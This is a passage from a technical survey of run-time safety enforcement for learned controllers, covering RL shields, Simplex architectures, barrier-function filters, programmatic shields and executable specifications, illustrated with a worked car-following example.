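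*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes such shields and connects them to standard training software. The user writes a model of the environment, a safety property and a threshold, for example a 5% risk over the next 15 steps. If no action meets the threshold, a shield placed before the learner allows the least risky ones. The library also supports models in which some parts of the environment behave randomly and others behave as badly as possible.

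The user must also write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The risk calculation relies on this translation being correct, so a mistake could make the shield look up the wrong state and allow a dangerous action.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

A threshold on each action does not bound the risk of a whole run. Suppose that driving too close to the car ahead for one half-second cycle carries a 1% chance of a collision, and that dropping back carries none. A shield with a 1% threshold allows the car to stay close in the first cycle because it can drop back afterwards. The same reasoning applies in every later cycle, so the shield never forces the car to drop back. If the car stays close for 100 cycles, or 50 seconds, the probability of a collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

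The shield could instead record the risks taken so far and forbid the car to stay close once the car has used up its allowance of risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that such schemes tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of past risks that did no harm. The paper favors the local rule but acknowledges that an agent shielded this way may violate the overall specification.

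Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and leave policies that are already safe unchanged. A worst-case shield does both if the specification allows no risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can do both.

For a permitted risk of 50%, the proof can be illustrated by a coin toss that sends the agent left or right. On each side, the agent can choose a safe action or one that always leads to disaster. A policy that takes the dangerous action only on the left, or only on the right, has a total risk of 50%, which the specification permits. A policy that takes it on both sides always ends in disaster.

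A shield that observes the agent going left has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield allows the dangerous action on both sides, some policies are unsafe, but if it blocks the action on one side, it interferes with a safe policy that takes the risk only on that side.

Heck and colleagues then examine what weaker guarantees are possible. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It starts with a budget equal to the permitted risk minus the lowest achievable risk. Each choice reduces the budget by the increase in risk times the probability of reaching that point. In the example, the dangerous action on the left uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the whole budget, so the shield allows it. The same calculation applies on the right, so the shield also allows the dangerous action there and therefore permits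 the reckless policy. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it cannot guarantee safety.

The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for the unobserved side and blocks the dangerous action on both sides. It guarantees safety, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a worst-case shield.

Saturated shields fall between these extremes. They are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed even one more policy. In the coin-toss example, one such shield allows the dangerous action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, though they have no algorithm that constructs one outright.

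They approach one step by step instead. The program starts with a worst-case shield and goes through choices that the agent has made or proposed, together with the history that led to each. It adds a choice to those the shield allows only if the overall risk stays within the limit. The program can do this only between training episodes. If it did so during an episode, it might accept the dangerous action on whichever side the coin sends the agent.

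The experiments used four models ranging from 15 to about 87,000 states. In a drone-delivery model with 1,859 states and a permitted risk of 20%, a reward-seeking agent without a shield had a 24% risk. The worst-case shield allowed about 21% of the agent's proposed choices. The shield built between episodes allowed 54%, and the measured risk was 16%.

In a power-management model with a permitted risk of 1%, a shield with a fixed limit on each choice allowed everything the reward-seeking agent did, and the total risk was 48%. The shield built between episodes kept the risk at about 1% and allowed 79% of choices, only slightly more than the worst-case shield's 77%.

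The greater permissiveness requires more memory and time. The worst-case shield added at most about 11 MB to the simulation, while the shields built from past choices added up to 432 MB. The shield built between episodes answered 700 to 1,800 queries per second, including simulation time, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the worst-case shield. Both are far faster than necessary for a car that makes two decisions per second. A more serious limitation is that all of these guarantees assume the probabilities are known exactly.

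### Learning the model during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption. Its method requires a list of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. As the agent explores, the program counts the outcomes of each action and estimates an interval for each probability. The intervals narrow with more data, and the program periodically computes a new shield from them.

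When an action's risk is known only as an interval, a shield can use either the upper or the lower bound. If the risk lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it.

A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show that an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose at random among all actions. This helps the agent find better routes, but as a result the shield can't guarantee safety during training.

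They tested the method in five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states and repeated each run 100 times. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, while the other gives more reward but the agent may slip into an unsafe state at each step. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table shows how the results depend on the number of steps the shield looks ahead.

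| Look-ahead (steps) | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a look-ahead of 75 steps gave no more protection than one of 6. In "gravity", each increase in look-ahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

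The shields used a risk threshold of 5%, but the final policy in an aircraft-avoidance task was unsafe in about 8% of episodes. The robust shield also did not always produce the safest policy. In this task, the agent found a mediocre route early and visited it often, so the shield had precise estimates for it and wide intervals for everything else. The shield then kept the agent on that route, although a less explored one might have been safer.

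Updating the shield more often did not reliably make episodes safer. Updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task, but lowered it from 8.2% to zero in "gravity".

If engineers know the environment's equations but not the values of some parameters, they can keep those parameters as symbols in a proof. Brorholt and colleagues cite *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) as an example of a shield that adapts in this way. For the car, writing the available braking as b instead of 5 m/s² would turn the invariant into p > v²/(2b).

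On a wet road, the shield might have to assume that the braking deceleration b is only known to be at least 3 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it would then require a gap of 16.7 m. Once measurements establish that b is at least 4 m/s², a gap of 12.5 m is enough. The same proof covers both cases, so nobody has to repeat it while the car is driving. The guarantee depends on the equations being correct and on each bound being true.

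### Extending what a shield can enforce

A specification may change while the system is running. If only the acceptable risk changes, TempestPy can update the shield with little computation, because it stores the risk of every action and can compare it with the new threshold. A new safety property requires a new computation over the whole model. Some shields avoid this by evaluating only the states the system can reach within a few steps, but they can miss dangers further ahead.

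The size of the environment model limits all of these methods. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, but warns that real applications may need far more. Engineers can shrink a model by leaving out features that don't affect safety. If they have verified part of the network's behaviour, they can also shrink the model by activating the shield only for the rest. Many of the underlying problems become undecidable if the shield sees only part of the state, or if several agents each have their own shield, so shields for such systems must use approximations that may block safe actions.

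#### Liveness

A shield can help with a liveness property such as "the drone eventually reaches its destination" by keeping the drone out of states from which this is impossible. For example, it can stop the drone from draining its battery too early. Avoiding such states is enough to ensure arrival if the agent is certain to try every allowed action eventually, as some exploring agents do. Otherwise, the drone could hover safely until the end of its mission without reaching its destination.

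To guarantee that the drone reaches its destination, the shield would have to force it in that direction at some point. No moment is clearly the right one, because the drone might have gone there by itself a little later. One proposed solution penalises each intervention and each violation, and has the shield minimise the total penalty.

Another approach is to write the specification in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic whose formulas have the form "if these conditions keep recurring, then these goals keep recurring". For the drone, this might be "if the landing site is free again and again, the drone lands again and again". If the site stays blocked, the condition fails and the formula is true even if the drone never lands.

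The shield then need not pursue any goal, much as it need not block actions in a paradise state. Repairing the specification means replacing the failed condition or weakening the goal, for example by accepting a second landing site. The shield then enforces a different requirement, and someone has to decide whether it is an acceptable substitute for the original.

#### Real-valued data

LTL modulo theories extends linear temporal logic with statements about numbers, for example that the gap at the next step exceeds half the current gap. Shields for such specifications can handle infinite or continuous domains, so engineers need not divide every quantity into cells. But continuous domains make synthesis theoretically harder, and a finite game can no longer list every state. Control engineers usually handle continuous actions with filters that work directly on the equations of motion.

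#### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends shields to rates of change. If a model records only positions, the difference between two successive positions gives the speed, three positions give the acceleration, and four give the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Limits on jerk matter because abrupt changes in force can injure passengers.

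Such a limit would change the answer for the car. If its acceleration can change by at most 2.5 m/s² per half-second cycle, it can brake at only 2.5 m/s² in the first cycle and at 5 m/s² after that when starting from constant speed. From a closing speed of 10 m/s, it needs 12.3 m instead of 10 m. At a gap of 16 m, the car can no longer hold its speed for another cycle, because only 11 m would remain.

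Checking a limit on jerk requires four successive positions, but Cano and colleagues prove that the shield needs to store only three, because the action under consideration determines the possible values of the fourth. In general, a shield for a property of order k stores k states, and some properties of that order cannot be enforced with fewer. The worst-case computation time grows as the number of states raised to the power k + 1, multiplied by the number of actions. Physical limits on movement reduce this time considerably, because a vehicle can reach only a few positions in one step.

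Cano and colleagues also describe an algorithm that handles the limits one at a time. It first discards position sequences that are unsafe because of their speed, then considers acceleration, and so on. The table compares it with a standard method that stores the full sequence and a direct method that stores one state fewer. All three compute a shield for a vehicle on a two-dimensional grid, with a time limit of 60 seconds.

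| Grid positions | Highest rate limited | Largest commanded move per step | Standard method | Direct method | One limit at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,681 | jerk | 4 by 4 cells | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s |
| 65,461 | rate of change of jerk | 12 by 6 cells | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s |
| 65,461 | rate of change of jerk | 16 by 6 cells | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s |

On the smaller grid, the standard method used 2.4 GB of memory and the other two used about 220 MB each. In the second row, the stepwise algorithm discarded almost 90% of the sequences using the limits on speed and acceleration alone, before it checked jerk. In the third row, where the vehicle could move faster and the limits were looser, it discarded none at that stage.

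## Switching and filtering in continuous control

The shields described so far choose from a finite list of actions, but a car's pedals offer a continuous range of accelerations. Control engineers usually enforce safety over such a range without dividing it into cells. They can switch to a simpler controller when the learned one proposes a dangerous action, or adjust the proposed action until it is safe. Engineers call both methods run-time assurance. Like monitors, these methods don't use the learned controller's internals, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without verifying the enforcer again, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

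### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed, a learned controller proposes an action, a fallback controller computes a safe one, and a decision module selects which one reaches the actuators.

A fallback can guarantee safety only from certain states. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls these states the fallback's recoverable region. In the running example, where the car's fallback is full braking, the invariant p > v²/(2·5) defines this region.

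In each cycle, the decision module predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. It passes the action if that state is recoverable, and otherwise switches to the fallback. At p = 16 and v = 10, accelerating at +2 m/s² would leave too little room to brake, so the module rejects that action and the car brakes at −5 m/s² instead. If the model is uncertain, the module has to compute all the states the action could lead to and check that every one is recoverable.

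A short formula describes the car's recoverable region, but there may be no such formula for an aircraft flying near mountains. In that case, the decision module can simulate the fallback from the predicted state. It accepts the proposed action if the simulated path stays safe until the vehicle reaches a condition it can safely maintain forever, such as a standstill or a holding circle. Engineers can adapt this method to a new vehicle or terrain by updating the simulation. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise. A simulation also calculates the path only at separate points, so it could miss a brief violation between them.

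### Handing control back to the network

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is safe, but the system may never complete its task. The simplest alternative is to return control as soon as the network proposes a recoverable action. The table shows the result if the network proposes +2 m/s² in every cycle.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap needed for +2 (m) | Acceleration applied (m/s²) |
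|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 10.0 | 17.35 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 11.63 | 7.5 | 11.23 | +2 |
| 1.0 | 7.63 | 8.5 | 13.53 | −5 |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 6.0 | 8.15 | −5 |
| 2.0 | 1.63 | 3.5 | 4.03 | −5 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.15 | −5 |

The closing speed reaches zero with 0.4 m to spare. If the fallback had kept control from the start, 6 m would have remained. Both runs satisfy the specification, but frequent switching, known as chatter, can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant.

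Phan and colleagues add a separate condition for returning control to the network. The decision module simulates the network's control for a fixed number of steps and returns control only if the fallback would not have to intervene in that time. In the example, simulating two cycles from the state at 0.5 s would show that the fallback has to intervene again half a second later, so the fallback would keep control. A simpler version returns control once the state is a set distance from the switching boundary.

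Their system, Neural Simplex, also retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing actions, but they don't reach the actuators. A simulator calculates the effect of each action over one step, and the training algorithm gives a large negative reward to unrecoverable actions. The proposal of +2 at 16 m would become a penalised training example while the real car brakes. Phan and colleagues avoid training the network on the fallback's actions because it might learn to imitate them and perform worse. Safety does not depend on successful retraining, since the decision module still checks every proposal.

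### Checking the fallback's plans at run time

Traditional Simplex requires a proof that the fallback controller is safe, which can be difficult to obtain if the equations of motion are nonlinear or the fallback is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with runtime checks.

Their decision module always stores a plan, which is a sequence of commands that it has already found to be safe. In each cycle, the fallback controller extends the learned controller's proposed command into a complete new plan. The module checks whether the whole plan is safe, including if its last command continues forever. If so, it stores the new plan and executes its first command. Otherwise, it executes the next command of the old plan.

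For the car at p = 16 and v = 10, the stored plan might be four cycles of full braking followed by zero acceleration forever, which ends with a closing speed of zero and a gap of 6 m. If the network proposes +2, even a plan that brakes fully from the second cycle ends in a collision, so the module rejects the proposal and applies −5. If the network proposes zero acceleration, the new plan is one cycle at zero acceleration, four of full braking, and then zero acceleration forever. This plan leaves a gap of 1 m, so the module accepts the proposal.

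The proof of safety is by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe one. If the fallback produces a bad plan or the check takes too long, the old plan still applies. The proof assumes that the module checks plans correctly, the model covers every possible disturbance, and someone supplies a safe initial plan.

A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, that the learned controller's commands always reach the actuators if every command is recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. A poor fallback can therefore cause unnecessary interventions without making the system unsafe.

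In one simulation, imperfect neural networks controlled 15 F-16 aircraft that had to cross a circle. Without enforcement, two aircraft collided. With Black-Box Simplex, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, moving like traffic on a roundabout.

### Filters based on a barrier function

A filter changes the proposed action as little as possible. Engineers often design one using a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is negative outside a chosen safe set and zero or positive inside it. For the car, h can be the gap minus the braking distance:

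h = p − v²/10.

The gap shrinks at rate v, and the closing speed changes at rate a, so h changes at rate −v(1 + a/5). To keep h from becoming negative, the filter could require this rate to be at least zero whenever h is zero. But it would then act only at the very edge of the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues describe a condition that applies throughout the set:

−v(1 + a/5) + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows the margin h to shrink quickly when it is large but not at all when it is zero, so a car that is still closing at zero margin must brake fully.

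In each cycle, the filter chooses the acceleration closest to the network's proposal from those between −5 and +2 that satisfy the condition. Because the condition is linear in a, this optimisation problem is a quadratic program, for which efficient solvers exist.

Suppose α(h) = kh with k > 0. At p = 16 and v = 10, h equals 6, and the condition becomes a ≤ 3k − 5. The filter then reduces an acceleration of +2 to −2 with k = 1 and to −3.5 with k = 0.5. Smaller values of k make the filter intervene earlier. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a filter with k = 1 starts to limit an acceleration of +2 when the gap falls below 24 m, whereas the Simplex module does not intervene until the gap falls to 17.35 m.

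With k = 2, the filter allows +1, which is unsafe. The condition limits the rate of change at one instant, but the car holds its acceleration for half a second. Accelerating at +1 for that long and then braking requires 16.15 m, more than the available 16 m. A controller with a fixed cycle needs a condition that covers the whole cycle, such as the inequality that defines the control envelope. With that inequality, the filter chooses the permitted acceleration nearest to +2, which is about 0.87, the envelope's limit.

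#### When no action satisfies the condition

The optimisation problem has no solution if every available action violates the condition. One cause is a poorly chosen barrier function. Suppose an engineer wants the gap to be at least the distance closed in one second and chooses h = p − v. With k = 1, the condition is a ≤ p − 2v. At p = 11 and v = 10, this requires −9 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver. The state is still safe, because full braking needs only 10 m.

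If the barrier function is the gap itself, its rate of change is −v. This does not depend on the acceleration, so the filter cannot use the condition to choose between accelerations. Engineers can instead use a higher-order barrier function, or a function like h = p − v²/10 that includes the braking distance. They must also prove that, in every state of the safe set, at least one available action satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large set with this property the key challenge of the method.

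Even with a suitable function, an event outside the model can push the system out of the safe set. If the front car suddenly brakes and leaves the follower at p = 9 and v = 10, no permitted action remains. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases. If the front car then holds its new speed, full braking can't prevent the collision, but it reduces the closing speed at impact from 10 to 3.2 m/s.

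A filter can also use model predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions leading to a known safe set. If the solver finds no new plan, the system continues with the previous one, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. This fallback resembles the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort enforcement methods for learning agents by how they change an action. Action replacement substitutes a safe action, such as the fallback's action or a random safe one, that need not resemble the agent's proposed action. Action projection chooses the safe action nearest to the proposed one, as a barrier-function filter does. Action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions, as a preemptive shield does.

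Suppose the car's network can choose −5, 0 or +2, and would choose +2 at p = 16 and v = 10. The table shows the state half a second after each method acts. "Distance to spare" is the gap minus the braking distance.

| Method | Acceleration (m/s²) | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Distance to spare (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to the fallback | −5 | 11.63 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Projection | about 0.87 | 10.89 | 10.44 | almost 0 |
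| Masking, if the network holds its speed | 0 | 11.00 | 10 | 1 |
| Masking, if the network brakes | −5 | 11.63 | 7.5 | 6 |

Projection stays closest to the network's proposed action but leaves the car at the edge of the safe set, where it has to brake fully in the next cycle. Krasowski and colleagues cite Fisac and colleagues' argument that moving away from danger as fast as possible works better than projection in uncertain real-world environments.

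The methods also affect which actions the agent explores during training. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 70% to +2, 20% to 0 and 10% to −5. Masking removes +2 and rescales the rest, so the agent holds its speed two thirds of the time and brakes one third of the time. For continuous actions, projection moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe range, so the agent tries boundary actions disproportionately often. Random replacement spreads these proposals evenly over the safe range.

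Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the full range of actions to fit inside the safe range, but their method requires both ranges to have the same centre. The car's full range, from −5 to +2, is centred on −1.5. At p = 16 and v = 10, the safe range is −5 to 0.87, and the largest part of it centred on −1.5 is −3.87 to 0.87, so the agent can no longer brake fully. At the same closing speed and a gap of less than about 13.4 m, no range with this centre is safe, even though full braking is still safe.

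### Fallbacks synthesised as short programs

Engineers can also have software write the enforcer. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu et al., 2019) describes a method for synthesising a short program that runs alongside a neural network. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He et al., 2024) shows such a program for a quadcopter whose state consists of an attitude angle η and an angular velocity ω.

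The program predicts the state that the network's command would produce. It then evaluates a barrier certificate, a fourth-degree polynomial with 15 terms that separates safe states from potentially unsafe ones. If the result is positive, the program replaces the network's command with −0.12η − 0.97ω. This formula is simple enough for a verification tool to check that it keeps the quadcopter safe.

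Shi and colleagues' own method, Aegis, avoids the polynomial. In their quadcopter example, the program calculates a safe command κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω and returns it whenever the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59. At η = 0.5 and ω = 0.2, κ is about −0.50, so the program replaces a network command of 0.3 but passes a command of 0.

Aegis starts from a program with blanks for the coefficients and the threshold. It proposes coefficients, searches for a state in which they fail, and uses that counterexample to improve them, repeating until verification succeeds. To minimise unnecessary interventions, it then chooses the threshold by Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to functions that are slow to evaluate. The program may still override safe actions, because the network's command can differ greatly from a safe command without being dangerous.

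Programs from Aegis reduced time overhead by a factor of 2.2 and memory overhead by a factor of 3.9 compared with those from Zhu and colleagues' method. They also intervened less often, by a factor of 1.5 on average. Shi and colleagues report that their programs corrected every unsafe command in the tests. After trying the programs without the networks, they concluded that safe and stable operation required both.

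### How enforcement affects training

An enforcer that acts during training changes the data the network learns from. When the network proposes +2 and the car brakes at −5, the training algorithm could record the proposal, the executed action or both, and add a penalty for the intervention.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They used five combinations of learning algorithm and action type, with ten random seeds for each. All three enforcement methods prevented violations throughout training, while agents without enforcement still committed violations after their learning had levelled off.

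On the quadrotor task, random replacement gave a higher average reward than projection or masking and intervened less often. Replacement and projection worked best when the algorithm recorded the action the network proposed and penalised each intervention. With this penalty, both methods gave a higher reward than the average agent without enforcement. Recording the executed action helped only projection and made replacement worse.

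Phan and colleagues found a more extreme difference on another inverted pendulum. They trained some networks on the fallback's corrected actions and penalised others for their own unrecoverable actions. In tests from 1,000 starting states, the networks trained on corrected actions produced an unrecoverable action in every run, while the penalised networks produced none. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because training runs ended after a penalised action but continued after a corrected one.

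#### Dependence on the enforcer

A network trained with an enforcer may never learn to avoid danger by itself. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied how often this happens by training 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They then tested each agent 100 times, both with and without the enforcer.

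The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, with an enforcer that simulated a fallback controller and switched to it when necessary.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with enforcer | Success without enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
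| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the enforcer, and that penalising interventions makes this less likely. The outcome varied between random seeds, so a single successful training run would be weak evidence that a training method avoids dependence. PPO, which learns from actions chosen by its current policy, produced dependent agents more often than SAC, which can also learn from older data.

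Agents trained without an enforcer, but with a penalty for actual violations, were consistently among the best when tested without an enforcer. These results do not show which agent performs best when the enforcer stays in place. If training must be safe from the start, for instance on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend an enforcer with penalties.

Of the four types of enforcer compared, the most effective for training switched to a fallback at the boundary of a precomputed safe set. Switching doesn't interfere until the last moment, so the agent can gather more varied experience. Barrier-function filters correct the agent earlier, which led to earlier successes in docking but slower improvement in reward.

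Hamilton and colleagues also tried to replicate earlier comparisons of safe and ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of these had given the safe agents easier starting states or more carefully tuned settings. Once the team corrected such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

### Use in aircraft

Run-time assurance already protects human pilots. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

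The system predicts the path of this fixed recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when the path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain. Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". They put preventing collisions last because pilots would switch off a system that intervened without good reason. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably be enough to make pilots switch it off.

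To decide when the system should intervene, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that a recovery would not disturb pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, reduce the buffer for low-level flying or turn the system off. These options suit a human pilot, but an engineer would be unlikely to let an unverified network turn the system off. The flight record supports the monitor and the recovery manoeuvre, but does not show how often a learned controller would trigger them.

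#### What the enforcer relies on

An enforcer acts on a measured state, so a measurement error can invalidate its decision. If the car's sensor reports a gap of 16 m when the real gap is 15.5 m, the projected acceleration of 0.87 leaves the car half a metre short of the distance it needs. Engineers can add a buffer to the safe set, but the enforcer then intervenes earlier.

Timing matters just as much. If the car holds its speed for one cycle at p = 16 and v = 10, it has 1 m to spare, which a 0.1 s delay in braking would use up. Mehmood and colleagues suggest setting time limits for both the controllers and the safety check, with a default plan ready if no answer arrives. They also suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that a crash there can't bring down the enforcer's operating system.

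The enforcer also needs to detect faults in its own inputs. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for values outside a reasonable range and for missing "heartbeat" signals, which components send regularly to show they are working. With a faulty navigation sensor, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed.

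#### The ASTM F3269 standard

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues report that its first edition was based on the Simplex architecture and that the second also allows other filter designs. The approach requires extensive verification of the monitor, the decision logic and the fallback, which offers a route to certification for aircraft whose main controller cannot meet existing standards by itself. Hobbs and colleagues still advise engineers to establish some confidence in that controller.

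The standard also describes systems with several recovery functions, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Their commands can conflict. An aircraft might have to enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground, and a decision module that handles the most urgent danger first would allow this. An integrated system could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the zone, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such a system would take much more time and money to develop.

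## Mixed programs that execute specifications

A mixed program contains its specification and has a solver execute it, whereas monitors, shields and filters surround an existing controller. The building block is the specification statement, which Carroll Morgan described in 1988. In its simplest form, v : [pre, post], it consists of a variable, a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition holds when the program reaches the statement, the statement changes only v, so that the postcondition holds afterwards. The statement does not specify how to find the new value.

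For the car in the running example, such a statement could choose the acceleration:

a : [v²/10 < p, −5 ≤ a ≤ 2 and vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/10 < p].

Ordinary statements would read the gap and the closing speed before the specification executes, and send the acceleration a to the actuators afterward. At p = 16 and v = 10, any acceleration from −5 to about 0.87 is a correct result.

Morgan intended these statements for reasoning on paper. A programmer replaces them one by one with ordinary code, following the laws of refinement. One of his examples computes the integer square root of s, the largest whole number whose square is at most s. A loop keeps two numbers, r and q, with r² ≤ s < q², and stops when q = r + 1. At an intermediate stage, the program contains a specification statement that requires only that p lie strictly between r and q. The finished program sets p to their midpoint.

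The intermediate program is mathematically complete, but an ordinary computer can't run it. In *Agile Specifications*, Rayside, Milicevic and colleagues (2009) proposed a mixed interpreter that executes both specifications and ordinary code, so that a programmer could test the program at every stage. A team could also test an email client before anyone has written its address book, by executing the address book's specification instead.

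### Running the square-root specification

Rayside and colleagues had built a prototype, and they tried it on the specification from which Morgan's derivation starts:

r : [r² ≤ s < (r + 1)²].

For s = 10, the answer should be 3. The interpreter returned 27. Further runs returned −12, 42 and −55, and eventually 3.

The prototype used 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127, and results outside this range wrap around by multiples of 256. The square of 27 is 729, which wraps to −39, and the square of 28 is 784, which wraps to 16. Since −39 ≤ 10 < 16, the number 27 satisfies the specification, as do 59 other 8-bit numbers. Wider integers don't help, because with 32 bits more than a billion numbers satisfy it, again about a quarter of the range.

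Morgan had defined r and s as natural numbers, which are never negative and have no upper limit. Rayside and colleagues rewrote the specification for the machine, using division to avoid overflow and leaving out the case s = 0:

r : [s > 0, r > 0 and r ≤ s/r and s/(r + 1) < r + 1].

Division here drops the remainder, so for s = 10 and r = 3 the conditions become 3 ≤ 3 and 2 < 4, which are both true. The interpreter returned 3 on the first try, and no other number satisfies the new version.

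They explain the mistake using the software engineer Michael Jackson's distinction between requirements, which concern only the problem, programs, which concern only the machine, and specifications, which connect the two. Morgan's formula was a requirement rather than a specification, because it described mathematical square roots and ignored how the machine calculates them. Experienced programmers make the same mistake. For almost a decade, a binary search in Java's standard libraries could overflow on arrays of more than about a billion elements, even though its author had copied it from a published algorithm with a proof.

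Overflow could make a mixed program for the car dangerous. Multiplying the envelope's inequality by 40 removes the fractions:

20v + 5a + (2v + a)² < 40p.

At p = 15 and v = 10, accelerating at +2 m/s² would require 694 < 600, which is false. But in 8-bit arithmetic, 694 wraps to −74 and 600 wraps to 88, so the solver could choose +2 even though that needs a gap of 17.35 m. At p = 16, the right-hand side is 640, which wraps to −128, the smallest 8-bit number, so no acceleration satisfies the inequality, not even full braking. With 16-bit integers, both calculations would be correct.

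#### Building a specification from tests

A mixed interpreter also lets a programmer develop a specification by trial and error. Rayside and colleagues began with test cases such as "the root of 9 is 3" and changed the formula until every test gave exactly the expected answer. The table shows the later attempts, all of which also require r > 0.

| Formula | Results for s = 10 | Results for s = 120 |
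|---|---|---|
| r = s/r | 3 | none |
| r ≤ s/r | 1 to 3 | 1 to 10 |
| r ≤ s/r and r ≥ s/r − 1 | 3 | none |
| r ≤ s/r and r ≥ s/(r + 1) − 1 | 2 or 3 | 10 |
| r ≤ s/r and r > s/(r + 1) − 1 | 3 | 10 |

The last formula is equivalent to the corrected specification. A test can fail here either because the formula excludes the right answer or because it also allows wrong ones.

### How Squander executes a specification

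*Unifying Execution of Imperative and Declarative Code* (Milicevic, Rayside and colleagues, 2011) presents Squander, a Java library developed from the prototype. Programmers write specifications as annotations in their Java code, and Squander executes them using a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The name is a joke about the computing time this wastes on easy tasks.

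One example solves Sudoku puzzles. Ordinary Java code creates the cells, using 0 for empty ones, and groups them into rows, columns and sub-grids, while three annotations specify the rest.

| Annotation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Invariant of each row, column and sub-grid | No number except 0 appears in more than one cell |
| Postcondition of the method "solve" | Every cell contains a number from 1 to n, the size of the puzzle |
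| Frame condition of "solve" | Only cells that contained 0 may change |

The body of "solve" is a single call to Squander, which first follows references from the puzzle object to every object it can reach. Along the way, it collects the annotations of those objects' classes and combines them into one formula.

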